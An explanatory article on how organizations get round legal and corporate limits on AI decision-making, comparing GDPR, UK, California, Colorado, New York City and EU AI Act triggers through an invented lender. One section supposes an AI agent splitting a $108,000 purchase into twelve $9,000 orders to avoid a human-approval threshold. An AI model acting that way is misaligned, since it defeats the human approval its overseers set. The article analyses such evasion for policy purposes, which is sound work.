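# Evading limits on AI decision-making by splitting decisions, relabeling them or calling them advice

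## What a limit on AI decision-making regulates, and why organizations would evade it

Governments, regulators and companies have begun to write delegation limits, which are rules that reserve some decisions, or parts of them, for humans or restrict how far AI may make them. For example, a data protection law may restrict what software can decide about a person without human involvement. A ministry may require an official to make the final decision on a benefit. An AI developer may list the choices it will not leave to its own systems. An organization can often follow the wording of such a rule while an AI system still determines the outcome, much as people have long followed the wording of tax and employment law while defeating its purpose.

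A hypothetical lender's policy requires a person to decide every loan. An AI system scores each application and marks it "approve" or "decline". A credit officer then spends about ten seconds opening the file, looking at the score and clicking a button, which almost always matches the system's answer. The officer is the formal decider, the person who signs, but the AI system is the functional decider, because its output settles what happens to the applicant.

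### The five elements of a limit

The one-line version of the lender's policy leaves out details that determine whether the lender has complied. Suppose the full text reads: "Software alone may not decide an application to this lender for new credit above £500; a credit officer must decide it. Changes to existing accounts are exempt." That text has five parts, and the lender could use each of them to evade the limit.

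A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a decision under the rule, in this case that software decides alone. The lender can remove the trigger without changing its AI by adding an officer who clicks to accept its outputs. This is called advisory framing, which means presenting an AI output as a recommendation although the person who receives it almost always adopts it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on human oversight of decision systems, describes how a regulation that left out systems with a human role created an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying any more about what the human did.

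The unit of decision is whatever the rule counts as one decision, which may be an act, a transaction, a case or a whole process. Under the lender's policy, the unit is an application. If the lender puts an automated "eligibility check" before the application form, and the check turns away six people in ten, the officers can carefully review every application and still have no part in most of the refusals. Splitting means dividing a decision into steps, amounts, systems or actors so that no part meets the trigger. This difficulty arises in data protection law. *Is That Your Final Decision?* sets out five complications in applying Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's provision on solely automated decisions, to processes with several stages, some manual and some automated. One is that an organization may automate the decision for only some of the people it deals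 with.

Organizations can also split a decision to stay below a rule's threshold, the size or seriousness at which the rule starts to apply. For example, a lender could give a borrower who wants £2,000 four £500 credit lines on the same afternoon, without an officer seeing any of them. Other thresholds depend on seriousness, such as the UK's test of whether a decision is "significant". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as significant, but usually not a film recommendation.

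The policy also binds only the lender and its staff. It doesn't cover a broker whose website ranks would-be borrowers with its own AI and forwards only the best-ranked, so the lender can leave the rejection of applicants to the broker's system. This is relocation, which means moving the choice that determines the outcome into a tool, vendor or setting that the rule does not cover.

Finally, the lender could exploit any exemption for changes to existing accounts. It could open an account for every newcomer with a limit of £1 and let the software raise the limit to £2,000 a minute later, which staff would record as a change to an existing account. This sort of relabeling changes the name or contractual description of an arrangement but not how it works. An exemption for account changes would be a large loophole, because one of the ICO's own examples of a decision without meaningful human involvement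 is a bank's algorithm deciding in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit.

The same evasion method can target more than one element of the policy; relabeling, for instance, can also target the trigger. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organizations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" and so do not report automated decision-making, which only 1% of UK businesses said they used in 2024. The ICO offers an innocent explanation, that many of these systems keep some human involvement, and this may well be right for most of them. But a firm whose staff spend only ten seconds on each decision could use the same labels.

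### Why anyone writes such a rule

The oldest reason for limiting AI decision-making is to protect the people affected by the decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight in the public sector, and traced them to two worries. One is that algorithms in courts, schools, policing and welfare have made many errors, often at the expense of women, minorities and people on low incomes. The other is that a fixed decision rule cannot respond to a case its designers did not foresee. For example, a lender's model cannot distinguish an applicant whose income collapsed for three months because of an operation from any other applicant with an unsteady income, while a loan officer can read the letter from the hospital. The paper also cites evidence that algorithms can make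 some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do. Policies that require human oversight are meant to combine this accuracy and consistency with a person's ability to respond to unforeseen cases.

A second reason is accountability. If a person made the decision, someone can explain the refusal and answer for it. Green doubts that oversight rules achieve this, and argues that they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto the frontline operator. The lender's credit officer could easily be blamed in this way, since her name is on every file.

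The third reason concerns whole economies and states more than any single applicant. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that institutions serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labor and thought to run. The second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, but it fades once machines do the work better and more cheaply. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even while each AI system successfully pursues the goals specified for its own task. In the lender's case, every score might be accurate and every loan sensible, yet after some years no person at any lender would be deciding who gets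 credit.

Kulveit and colleagues' proposed remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy in particular domains. They consider limits on AI influence mostly stopgaps, though possibly important ones. They argue that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, so companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law".

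### What genuine review costs

Invented numbers again illustrate the incentive. If an officer takes twenty minutes to read a loan file properly, she can review 24 files in an eight-hour day. If she spends ten seconds on each, she can review 2,880. A rival that accepts ten-second reviews needs one officer for every 120 the careful lender needs, and it can use the savings to offer lower rates.

Wages are only part of it, because the relative cost of review rises as everything around it speeds up. Suppose a loan once took two hours of staff work, of which the officer's judgment took twenty minutes. Skipping the judgment would have saved a sixth of the time. Now software cuts the other hundred minutes to one. The file takes 21 minutes, and skipping the judgment saves 95% of them. The general statement of this is Amdahl's law, from computing: if automation speeds up a share *p* of a process by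 a factor *s*, the whole process becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* grows. With five-sixths of the work automated, the careful lender can never be more than six times as fast as it used to be. The careless one, at a minute a file and a few seconds for the click, is already more than a hundred times as fast.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, apply the same law to the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI agents now do much of the research and engineering. The steps that people still do become the bottleneck. Anthropic, one of these companies, reports that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The more steps a company automates, the more it therefore loses by holding back on the rest, especially where companies expect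 an early lead to last. For now, people at these firms still make the major go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want each firm to publish a list of "non-delegable decisions", such as approving a large training run or deploying a model internally, which would be a delegation limit inside the firm. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Without a defined unit of decision, nobody could tell whether the company had kept to such a limit.

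The strength of this pressure in ordinary business is less certain. Kulveit and colleagues claim that strict oversight puts a firm at a significant disadvantage, but this is a forecast from incentives, and it fits some cases badly. When a mortgage waits three weeks for a property survey, twenty minutes of an officer's time adds to the wage bill but doesn't delay the loan. A lender also has its own reason to keep an officer who catches expensive mistakes. The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey of UK finance in which 75% of firms used AI and 55% of the applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous. The low figure doesn't show that firms have resisted the pressure, because it counts only cases where the human was removed altogether, and the invented lender would fall among the other 98%.

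Competition also explains why a firm may want a strict rule for everybody and still evade it. If every lender spends twenty minutes reading each file, none loses business to the others. The first lender to stop gains the most, especially if it can still tell customers and regulators that a person decides every loan.

### Evasion, avoidance and adjustment

Used loosely, "evasion" covers every maneuver described so far, but tax law uses more precise terms. An international definition quoted in *Tax Avoidance*, a reference work for UK tax practitioners, confines evasion to "wilful and conscious non-compliance", by fraud or other illegal means. Avoidance keeps to the wording of the law. *Avoidance Handling Process*, an internal manual of the UK tax authority, HMRC, describes it as bending the rules to gain an advantage "that Parliament never intended", often through contrived transactions with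 little other purpose. The manual separates both from tax planning, in which a taxpayer uses a relief for its intended purpose, such as by saving in a pension scheme.

The lender can do all three. It evades the rule if it runs a script that clicks "approve" under the officer's login, or records a twenty-minute review that never took place, because it breaks the rule and hides the breach. It avoids the rule if it issues four credit lines of £500 to one borrower in an afternoon, which defeats the threshold's purpose without breaking the rule or concealing anything. It makes a legitimate adjustment if it hires enough officers to read the files, or takes the AI off scoring and has it check documents for completeness, because these change its process as the rule intends.

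Adjustment can even reduce the number of human decisions. Under the ICO's guidance, a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made that decision itself, and the software that rejects other cards only applies it. A lender's managers could set a minimum income in the same way, but they could not claim the scoring model's decisions as their own. The ICO considers a system that evaluates a person's history to be making its own judgment, and it does not count designing or building the system as human involvement in its later decisions.

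Whether an act avoids a rule or adjusts to it depends on the rule's purpose. Lending £500 each to four different people complies with the threshold, but splitting a £2,000 loan to one person into four avoids it, even though the accounts look identical. The ten-second click is harder to classify because the answer depends on which of the three reasons for having a limit applies. If the policy exists only to prevent mistakes, and the model makes fewer mistakes than the officers do, the click may defeat very little of that purpose. If the policy exists so that someone can explain a refusal, the click defeats it however accurate the score is. On the argument about gradual disempowerment, something is lost even when the loans are good and a name is on the file. If the drafter doesn't state the policy's purpose, avoidance is hard to prove later.

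### When sign-off fails without a plan

All of this could have happened without anyone at the lender intending it. The officers may have begun by reading every file, found that the score was usually right, and read a little less each month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects the mechanisms from several decades of research on automation. People who must approve one prompt after another stop attending to what they approve. They accept suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and agree more readily if they see the machine's answer before forming their own. They also lose the skill of spotting errors when they rarely use it, so a system that performs better leaves its overseers less prepared for its failures. The paper is a position paper about AI agents, which produce far more material than a loan score does, but the tendencies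 it describes are not limited to agents.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets also lead reviewers to accept the system's outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them, and that deferring is then a rational response to the job. In some cases, human review is not feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too quickly for a person to take part. Green concludes from the research he reviewed that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions that the 41 policies assign to them.

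A lender that deliberately evades its policy and a lender that gradually slips into ten-second approvals can leave the same records, and an applicant whom the software wrongly refused is no better off with the second. If liability depends on motive, only the first lender is liable. The ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement are instead whether the reviewer has the training to understand the system's output, takes the relevant data into account, and has the authority to change the result before it reaches the applicant. Both lenders fail those criteria, and so does an honest firm that checks only a sample of its decisions, because no human is involved in the rest.

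## The words that bring a decision under existing rules

The invented lender's policy applies when "software alone" decides. Real laws word this condition differently, and the wording determines what an organization has to change to avoid being covered. A firm can avoid the narrowest laws by adding a competent reviewer, but to avoid the broadest it has to stop using the AI's output for anything that affects the result.

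### "Solely" in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Regulators and some courts have read "solely" more strictly than its literal meaning, which would exempt any firm where a person touches the file. According to a comparison of the regimes published by Mondaq, the human involvement has to be meaningful, so having a person rubber-stamp the output doesn't take a decision out of Article 22. A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs an officer who actually reads the files, though the article doesn't specify how much reading is enough.

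The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put this reading into statute. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated in the UK if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but leaves the detail to the ICO's guidance and to ministers, who may specify by regulation which kinds of case have such involvement.

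The Act also loosened the restrictions on decisions that fall under the rule. A UK firm may now leave most significant decisions to software if it tells the people affected, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A UK lender with a weak review process therefore has less reason than a French one to pretend that its staff make the decisions, since if it admits that software makes them, it mainly has to notify applicants and give them a way to appeal.

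The EU may move the same way. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed recasting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are lawful. A firm could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would soften the rule but still cover the same decisions. It still appears to be only a proposal, since Mondaq's 2026 comparison treats the existing wording as current law.

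### How California's trigger shrank

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that "replaces" or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about employment, housing, education, finance and healthcare. They define "substantially replaces" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, so the phrase is closer to "solely" than it sounds. Businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Those already using it must comply by 1 January 2027.

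They also define human involvement, through three conditions that a reviewer must meet together:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Each condition rules out a familiar kind of token reviewer: a clerk who can't interpret a credit score, an officer who looks only at the score, or a junior who needs a manager's permission to disagree. But the definition sets no minimum review time and requires neither a written reason nor a record of how often reviewers disagree. A trained officer with full authority who skims each file for forty seconds could plausibly claim to meet it. Mondaq's comparison suggests that always following the system's recommendation may give grounds to infer rubber-stamping, but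 an investigator would have to draw that inference later.

The first draft, of November 2024, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning technology whose output is a key factor in a person's decision. That wording would have covered the lender's score even if an officer spent twenty minutes on every file. CalChamber (2025), the state's business lobby, objected that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and argued that the opt-out "must be limited to significant decisions made without human involvement". In May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace" and adopted almost exactly that limit. Its board approved the text in July.

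The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* attributes the change to public comments that favored closer alignment with other jurisdictions, and to a wish to simplify implementation "at this time". The agency may revisit the definition later. In the same revision, it removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. CalChamber got the wording it asked for, but that doesn't prove its letter was decisive, because other commenters also wanted a narrower definition and the GDPR offered a respectable precedent.

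The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" as unnecessary. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions, so renaming the software does not exempt it.

### "Primarily relies" and "substantially assist"

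California's legislature chose a different trigger for the workplace. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 7, in 2025. He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it applies to discipline and dismissal, but not to hiring or scheduling. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee that it did so.

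An employer can avoid "solely" by adding a person to the decision. To avoid "primarily", it has to show that something other than the output carried more weight, and the statute doesn't define how to weigh the two. An employer that can't show this can still comply easily, because the reviewer may corroborate the decision "using data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" ("ADS" is the automated system). Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because his scanner recorded forty idle minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds forty idle minutes and confirms the recommendation, although the packer spent them helping an injured colleague. An earlier version of the bill would have made this harder, because, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The final text omits that duty.

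The Act is stronger on proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of its other reasons for the decision will struggle to prove the first.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit and notice for certain hiring and promotion tools. Its definition, quoted in JD Supra's *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*, covers tools used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That wording alone would cover a score that helps a recruiter choose. The city's implementing rules narrowed the definition to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions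 drawn from other factors.

An employer can therefore avoid the law by adjusting a formula. Suppose it ranks candidates by the average of an AI score and an interview mark, both out of 100. Neither has more weight, so the tool is outside the definition. But if interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75 while AI scores run from 20 to 90, the interview can move a candidate's total by at most 2.5 points and the AI score can move it by 35, so the tool determines nearly the whole ranking despite its nominal weight of one half.

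### "Materially influence" in Colorado

Colorado has the widest trigger of the group. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers consequential decisions in fields such as lending, employment, housing and education. It applies if an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". A person's signature doesn't change whether the law applies, and even a careful reading by that person may not. To fall outside the law, the lender would have to make the score a trivial factor, keep it from the officer or replace it with an excluded tool.

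The Act excludes tools that a person uses only to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A lender could try to use this exclusion by replacing its scores with software-written summaries. The one-page summary of an applicant's file might open with the missed payments and leave out a letter from the hospital. If it called the applicant "unreliable", the lender would probably lose the exclusion, because draft state rules treat any opinion or characterization as an inference that can trigger the law. The lender would be harder to catch if the summary only selected true facts.

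The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two interpretations of material influence, which triggers the law. Both presume material influence if an output about a person reaches the decision-maker in time and matches the result. To rebut this under the wider version, a firm must prove that the output had no more than a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact", for example with a judgment that the officer recorded before seeing the score. Under the narrower version, it need only prove that the output was "not a substantial factor", and it could point to an officer with the authority and knowledge to decide, who analyzed substantial other information that supported the same result. If an officer reads the whole file with the score in view and agrees with the score, the law would probably cover the lender under the wider version but might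 not under the narrower one.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted an even narrower trigger. It said the statutory threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked for a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act where "a human retains full decision authority". The credit officer who spends ten seconds on each case has full authority but never uses it, so the presumption would exempt the practice the trigger was meant to cover.

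The department published a revised draft on 6 October. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the chosen standard as closer to California's, but with the rebuttable presumption still in place. In one of the draft's examples, a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files (National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026). On 26 October, the day of the hearing, Crenshaw asked for a narrower presumption on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

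The rulemaking was still under way on 10 November, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), and a court order is blocking enforcement for now. Ten days later, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the two states in *A view from DC* under the heading "Vastly different thresholds". The final rules may bring the two thresholds closer.

### The EU AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for public benefits, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk whether or not a human signs off on the decision. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems and does not exempt them from the category. Under this year's amendment, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products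 from 2 August 2028.

Article 6(3) does let some systems out if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. A system qualifies if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
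- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

None of the four exemptions is available if the system profiles people. The lender's scoring model therefore can't use them, even if the lender calls the score "preparatory", because predicting whether someone will repay is profiling. To leave the category, the lender would have to give the system different work, such as indexing payslips. The weak point is that the provider makes the first assessment itself and can interpret "preparatory" broadly. For example, a tool that chooses the order in which an officer sees documents doesn't appear to evaluate anyone, but it may influence every decision.

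The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. The guidelines interpret the classification rules in three parts, covering general principles, regulated products and the Annex III uses, and give practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission has put them out for consultation and still presents them as a draft, so a provider that relies on an example now risks the final version being different.

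| Law | Trigger | Date of application | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | 25 May 2018 | No measure of how much human involvement is enough |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement" | February 2026 | "Meaningful" depends on guidance and possible regulations |
| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 | A qualified reviewer may still agree with everything |
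| California SB 947 | Employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on the system | 1 July 2027 | "Primarily" has no definition; the same data can corroborate the output |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions | 1 January 2023; enforced from 5 July 2023 | Equal nominal weights can hide a dominant score |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output "materially influences" a decision | 1 January 2027 | Summarizing tools; final rules pending |
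| EU AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | System intended for a listed use | 2 December 2027 | Unlisted uses; providers classify their own systems |

### What a wider or narrower trigger costs

The objection to wide triggers is that they cover ordinary office work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warns that the proposed rules could reach "a broad range of ordinary business activity". Colorado's legislators evidently saw the problem, because they excluded fourteen named technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. A law that applies whenever an output had some influence on a decision needs such a list, since almost any figure on a manager's screen has some influence.

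National Law Review notes that California's rules can cover a spreadsheet if it replaces a human decision, and an earlier draft gave the example of one used to decide promotions. A trigger can therefore cover many kinds of technology but apply only when people rely on it heavily. A manager who sorts staff by sales and then thinks about whom to promote is outside both states' rules. If she adds a machine-learned column for "promotion potential", Colorado's spreadsheet exclusion no longer applies, but she can stay outside California's rules by reviewing each case properly.

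Comparing three versions of the lender makes the choice clearer. The first lets the software decide alone, the second relies on ten-second clicks by staff, and the third has officers who read every file with the score in front of them. Every trigger described here for lending covers the first. A narrow trigger, properly enforced, also covers the second, but that lender has a strong incentive to make the clicks look like real review, because a convincing reviewer would exempt it from the whole rule. Colorado's statute largely removes that incentive. It may also cover the third lender, in which case the twenty minutes its officers spend on each file would not exempt it.

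This matters less if the duties are light. Colorado lets a lender use its score but requires notice, an explanation within thirty days of an adverse outcome, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review on request where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A lender can meet those duties across thousands of loans, and they benefit an applicant even when the officer was diligent. A wide trigger attached to an outright ban would be much harder to justify, because it would forbid officers to look at a useful score.

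When a rule does reserve the decision to a person, its trigger has to separate genuine review from imitation, and the drafter can at least choose who bears the burden of proof. Colorado's draft presumption and SB 947 both put that burden on the organization, which holds the files, the timings and the reviewers' records. Some of the extra work falls on honest firms, which have to document judgments they already make. A dishonest firm can also produce paperwork, such as a box that every officer ticks to confirm an "independent assessment" before the score appears.

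## Splitting one decision into steps that each escape the rule

Article 22 applies to "a decision" without defining the word, and a company's spending limit may apply to "a commitment" without specifying whether two orders on the same day count as one. An organization that can choose where one decision stops and the next begins can often choose whether the rule applies. The four main ways to split a decision are by amount, by time, by function and by actor.

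Splitting a decision by amount keeps each sum below a threshold, as with the invented lender's four £500 credit lines. A decision can also be split over time. The lender's software could raise a customer's credit limit by £40 a month, a change few people would call a significant decision. After four years, the customer could borrow £1,920 more than any officer had approved.

Splitting by function gives each stage of a decision to a different tool. One tool filters the loan applications, another scores them, another ranks them and another drafts the refusal letter, which an officer signs. The vendor of each tool can truthfully say that it doesn't make the decision. Splitting by actor divides the work among several companies or AI agents. For example, a broker's agent might collect the documents, while a credit bureau supplies a risk estimate and a pricing firm sets the interest rate. Each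 can then point to the others when an applicant asks who turned her down.

AI makes all four easier because an extra step in software takes almost no staff time. When people did the work, each extra step took somebody's time, which discouraged firms from adding steps only to avoid a rule.

### Twelve orders of $9,000

Suppose a company requires a human to approve any commitment above $10,000 that an AI agent makes. The agent has to buy $108,000 of laboratory equipment, and it places twelve orders of $9,000 each without anyone's approval. Whether this breaks the rule depends on whether the limit applies to each order or to the whole purchase, which is almost eleven times the limit.

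The rule caps each order but not the total, so the agent's spending is limited only by how many orders it can place. At one $10,000 order a minute, it could commit $4.8 million in an eight-hour day without anyone's approval.

This can happen without the company planning it. If approval takes two days and the company judges the agent by how quickly purchases go through, an agent that adjusts to past results could settle on small orders because they are faster. The company's managers might notice only that they had fewer requests to approve.

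The obvious fix is an aggregation rule, which applies the threshold to the total of linked acts, as cash-reporting law does. The drafter then has to define "linked". If the company adds up all orders to one supplier within 30 days, the second order brings the total to $18,000 and a manager has to approve it, but the agent could avoid this by using twelve suppliers. If the company adds up everything one agent spends, it could still split the orders among twelve agents. Adding up all spending on one project would cover both cases, if someone assigns each order to the right project. Broader definitions also require approval for more innocent purchases. Under a monthly total for each agent, a manager would have to approve $30 of printer paper once the agent had spent its $10,000.

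### Ten finalists from a thousand applicants

Splitting by function is harder to measure, because the stages have no common unit such as dollars. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. An AI system cuts them to ten, and a manager reads those ten carefully and freely picks one person. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose the new employee, but the AI system alone rejected 990 of the 999 unsuccessful applicants, or about 99%.

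Counting rejections ignores the fact that the manager had a real choice among the finalists. One way to give her credit for it is to measure how far each stage narrowed the field, on a logarithmic scale:

AI's share = log(1000/10) / log(1000) = 2/3.

On this scale, cutting 1,000 applicants to 100 counts as much as cutting 100 to ten or ten to one. The AI made two of these three cuts, so it had done two thirds of the selection before the manager began.

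This measure assumes that all 1,000 applicants had an equal chance at the start. If 900 of them lacked a license the law requires for the job, any honest procedure would have rejected them. The real choice was among the other 100, and the AI's share of it was log(100/10)/log(100), or one half.

The measure also assumes that the manager was equally likely to pick any of the ten finalists. But the AI might rank them, and she might pick the top one 91% of the time, with the other nine equally likely to get the rest. Choosing one person from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, counting each halving of the field as one bit. If all ten finalists were equally likely, the manager's choice would supply 3.3 of those bits. When she favors the top-ranked finalist this heavily, her choice supplies only about 0.7, by the standard formula for uncertainty (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each finalist's chance), so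 the AI's share rises to about 93%. The measure doesn't account for the quality of the judgment either, so a lottery that reduced 1,000 applicants to ten would also get a share of two thirds.

It is uncertain whether Article 22 covers the 990 rejections. The employer could argue that they weren't significant, because an average applicant lost only a one-in-a-thousand chance of the job. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale raise the question of whether significance depends on the effects a decision could have or only on those it did have. They also point out that an automated early stage can rule out a result whatever people do later. They doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent answers for many real processes. In a 2022 review of their article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt thought the law's focus on the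 last step was perhaps the most serious problem. The earlier automated steps determine which options the person at the end can choose from.

The one-in-a-thousand argument is also weaker if many employers buy the same filter. An applicant it always rejects could apply for 200 jobs without a person reading her file.

### The EU's draft rule on combined systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would classify split systems under the AI Act by their combined function. If several AI systems have a combined purpose or joint outputs that "materially influence an individual decision", "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The Commission's stated reason is to prevent circumvention. It would apply the same principle to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

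Suppose the employer uses one tool to extract text from CVs, another to score the applicants and a third to summarize each finalist. On its own, the text extractor could probably qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Under the draft, it loses that exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence the hiring decision. The employer's vendor therefore can't split a high-risk system into several exempt ones.

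A carve-out covers procedural and preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. In separate examples from the European Commission, software that handles visa files can qualify for an exemption when it scans documents, converts them to text, puts them in fixed folders or marks exact duplicates. It may not hide documents, label them "useful" or "less useful", rank them in a way that evaluates them or suggest what the official should do next. This partly answers the worry about a tool that only chooses the order in which an officer reads a file, because the tool would lose the procedural exemption if its ordering reflected a judgment about what matters.

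A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance may also count as preparatory because it doesn't evaluate the case, but a tool that recommends a result for the case doesn't count.

The carve-out is narrow if read literally. A scanner may keep its exemption when its text goes to a human reader, but arguably loses it when the text goes to a scoring model, because the scanner then feeds an output that influences the decision. This makes some sense, since a scanner that misreads "2016" as "2019" could change an applicant's score. But the scanner's seller may not know what customers will connect it to.

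Classification also depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, which is a problem when an employer combines tools from three vendors, none of which intended the combination. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, notes that a business using an AI system can take on a provider's duties if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This rule would probably make the employer responsible in some of these cases, though an employer that only connected three office tools might not realize it.

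Providers still assess their own systems first, so Wesley Horion, a technology regulation expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, goes a little too far when he says that the draft "effectively closes potential avenues for fragmentation or artificial segmentation". Providers must document and register any exemption they claim. National authorities can later re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. The threat of a fine depends on an authority checking whether a registered exemption is justified.

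The draft also isn't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that systems already in use when the Annex III duties begin in December 2027 will come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It mentions separate treatment for systems that public authorities use. A provider could therefore also try to split a significant change over time, replacing an old system through a series of updates and calling each one minor.

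The draft rule on combined systems would not cover the twelve equipment orders, even once finalized. Buying laboratory equipment isn't an Annex III use. A single agent also placed all the orders, and the rule for combining separate systems doesn't add up successive actions by the same one.

### Whether small automated steps add up under Article 22

Only a rule that adds up successive acts would cover the rising credit limit. Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that Article 22 already does this. Under his "cumulative" doctrine, a series of automated steps can fall under the article if their total effect on someone's livelihood, credit, services or public benefits is significant, even if no single step's effect is. His examples include software that continually adjusts credit limits and filters that keep certain groups of job applicants from ever reaching a human.

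He argues partly from the purpose of Article 22. If it exists to protect people from unchecked algorithmic power, it shouldn't matter whether a company exercises that power in one step or in fifty. He adds that courts may look at what a process does rather than how it is structured when a company has divided it into minor steps to avoid having a decisive one. The rest of his argument relies on case law, which supports some parts of the doctrine much better than others.

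The most important case is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, about Germany's main credit bureau. Mike reports that the court held that producing a credit score automatically could itself be an automated decision, especially where the score significantly influences whether someone else grants a loan. A bureau and a bank therefore can't escape Article 22 merely because one calculates the score and the other refuses the loan. The ruling is strong authority against splitting a decision by function or by actor. But it concerned a single score that strongly influenced what followed, so it doesn't establish that many insignificant outputs add up to a significant one.

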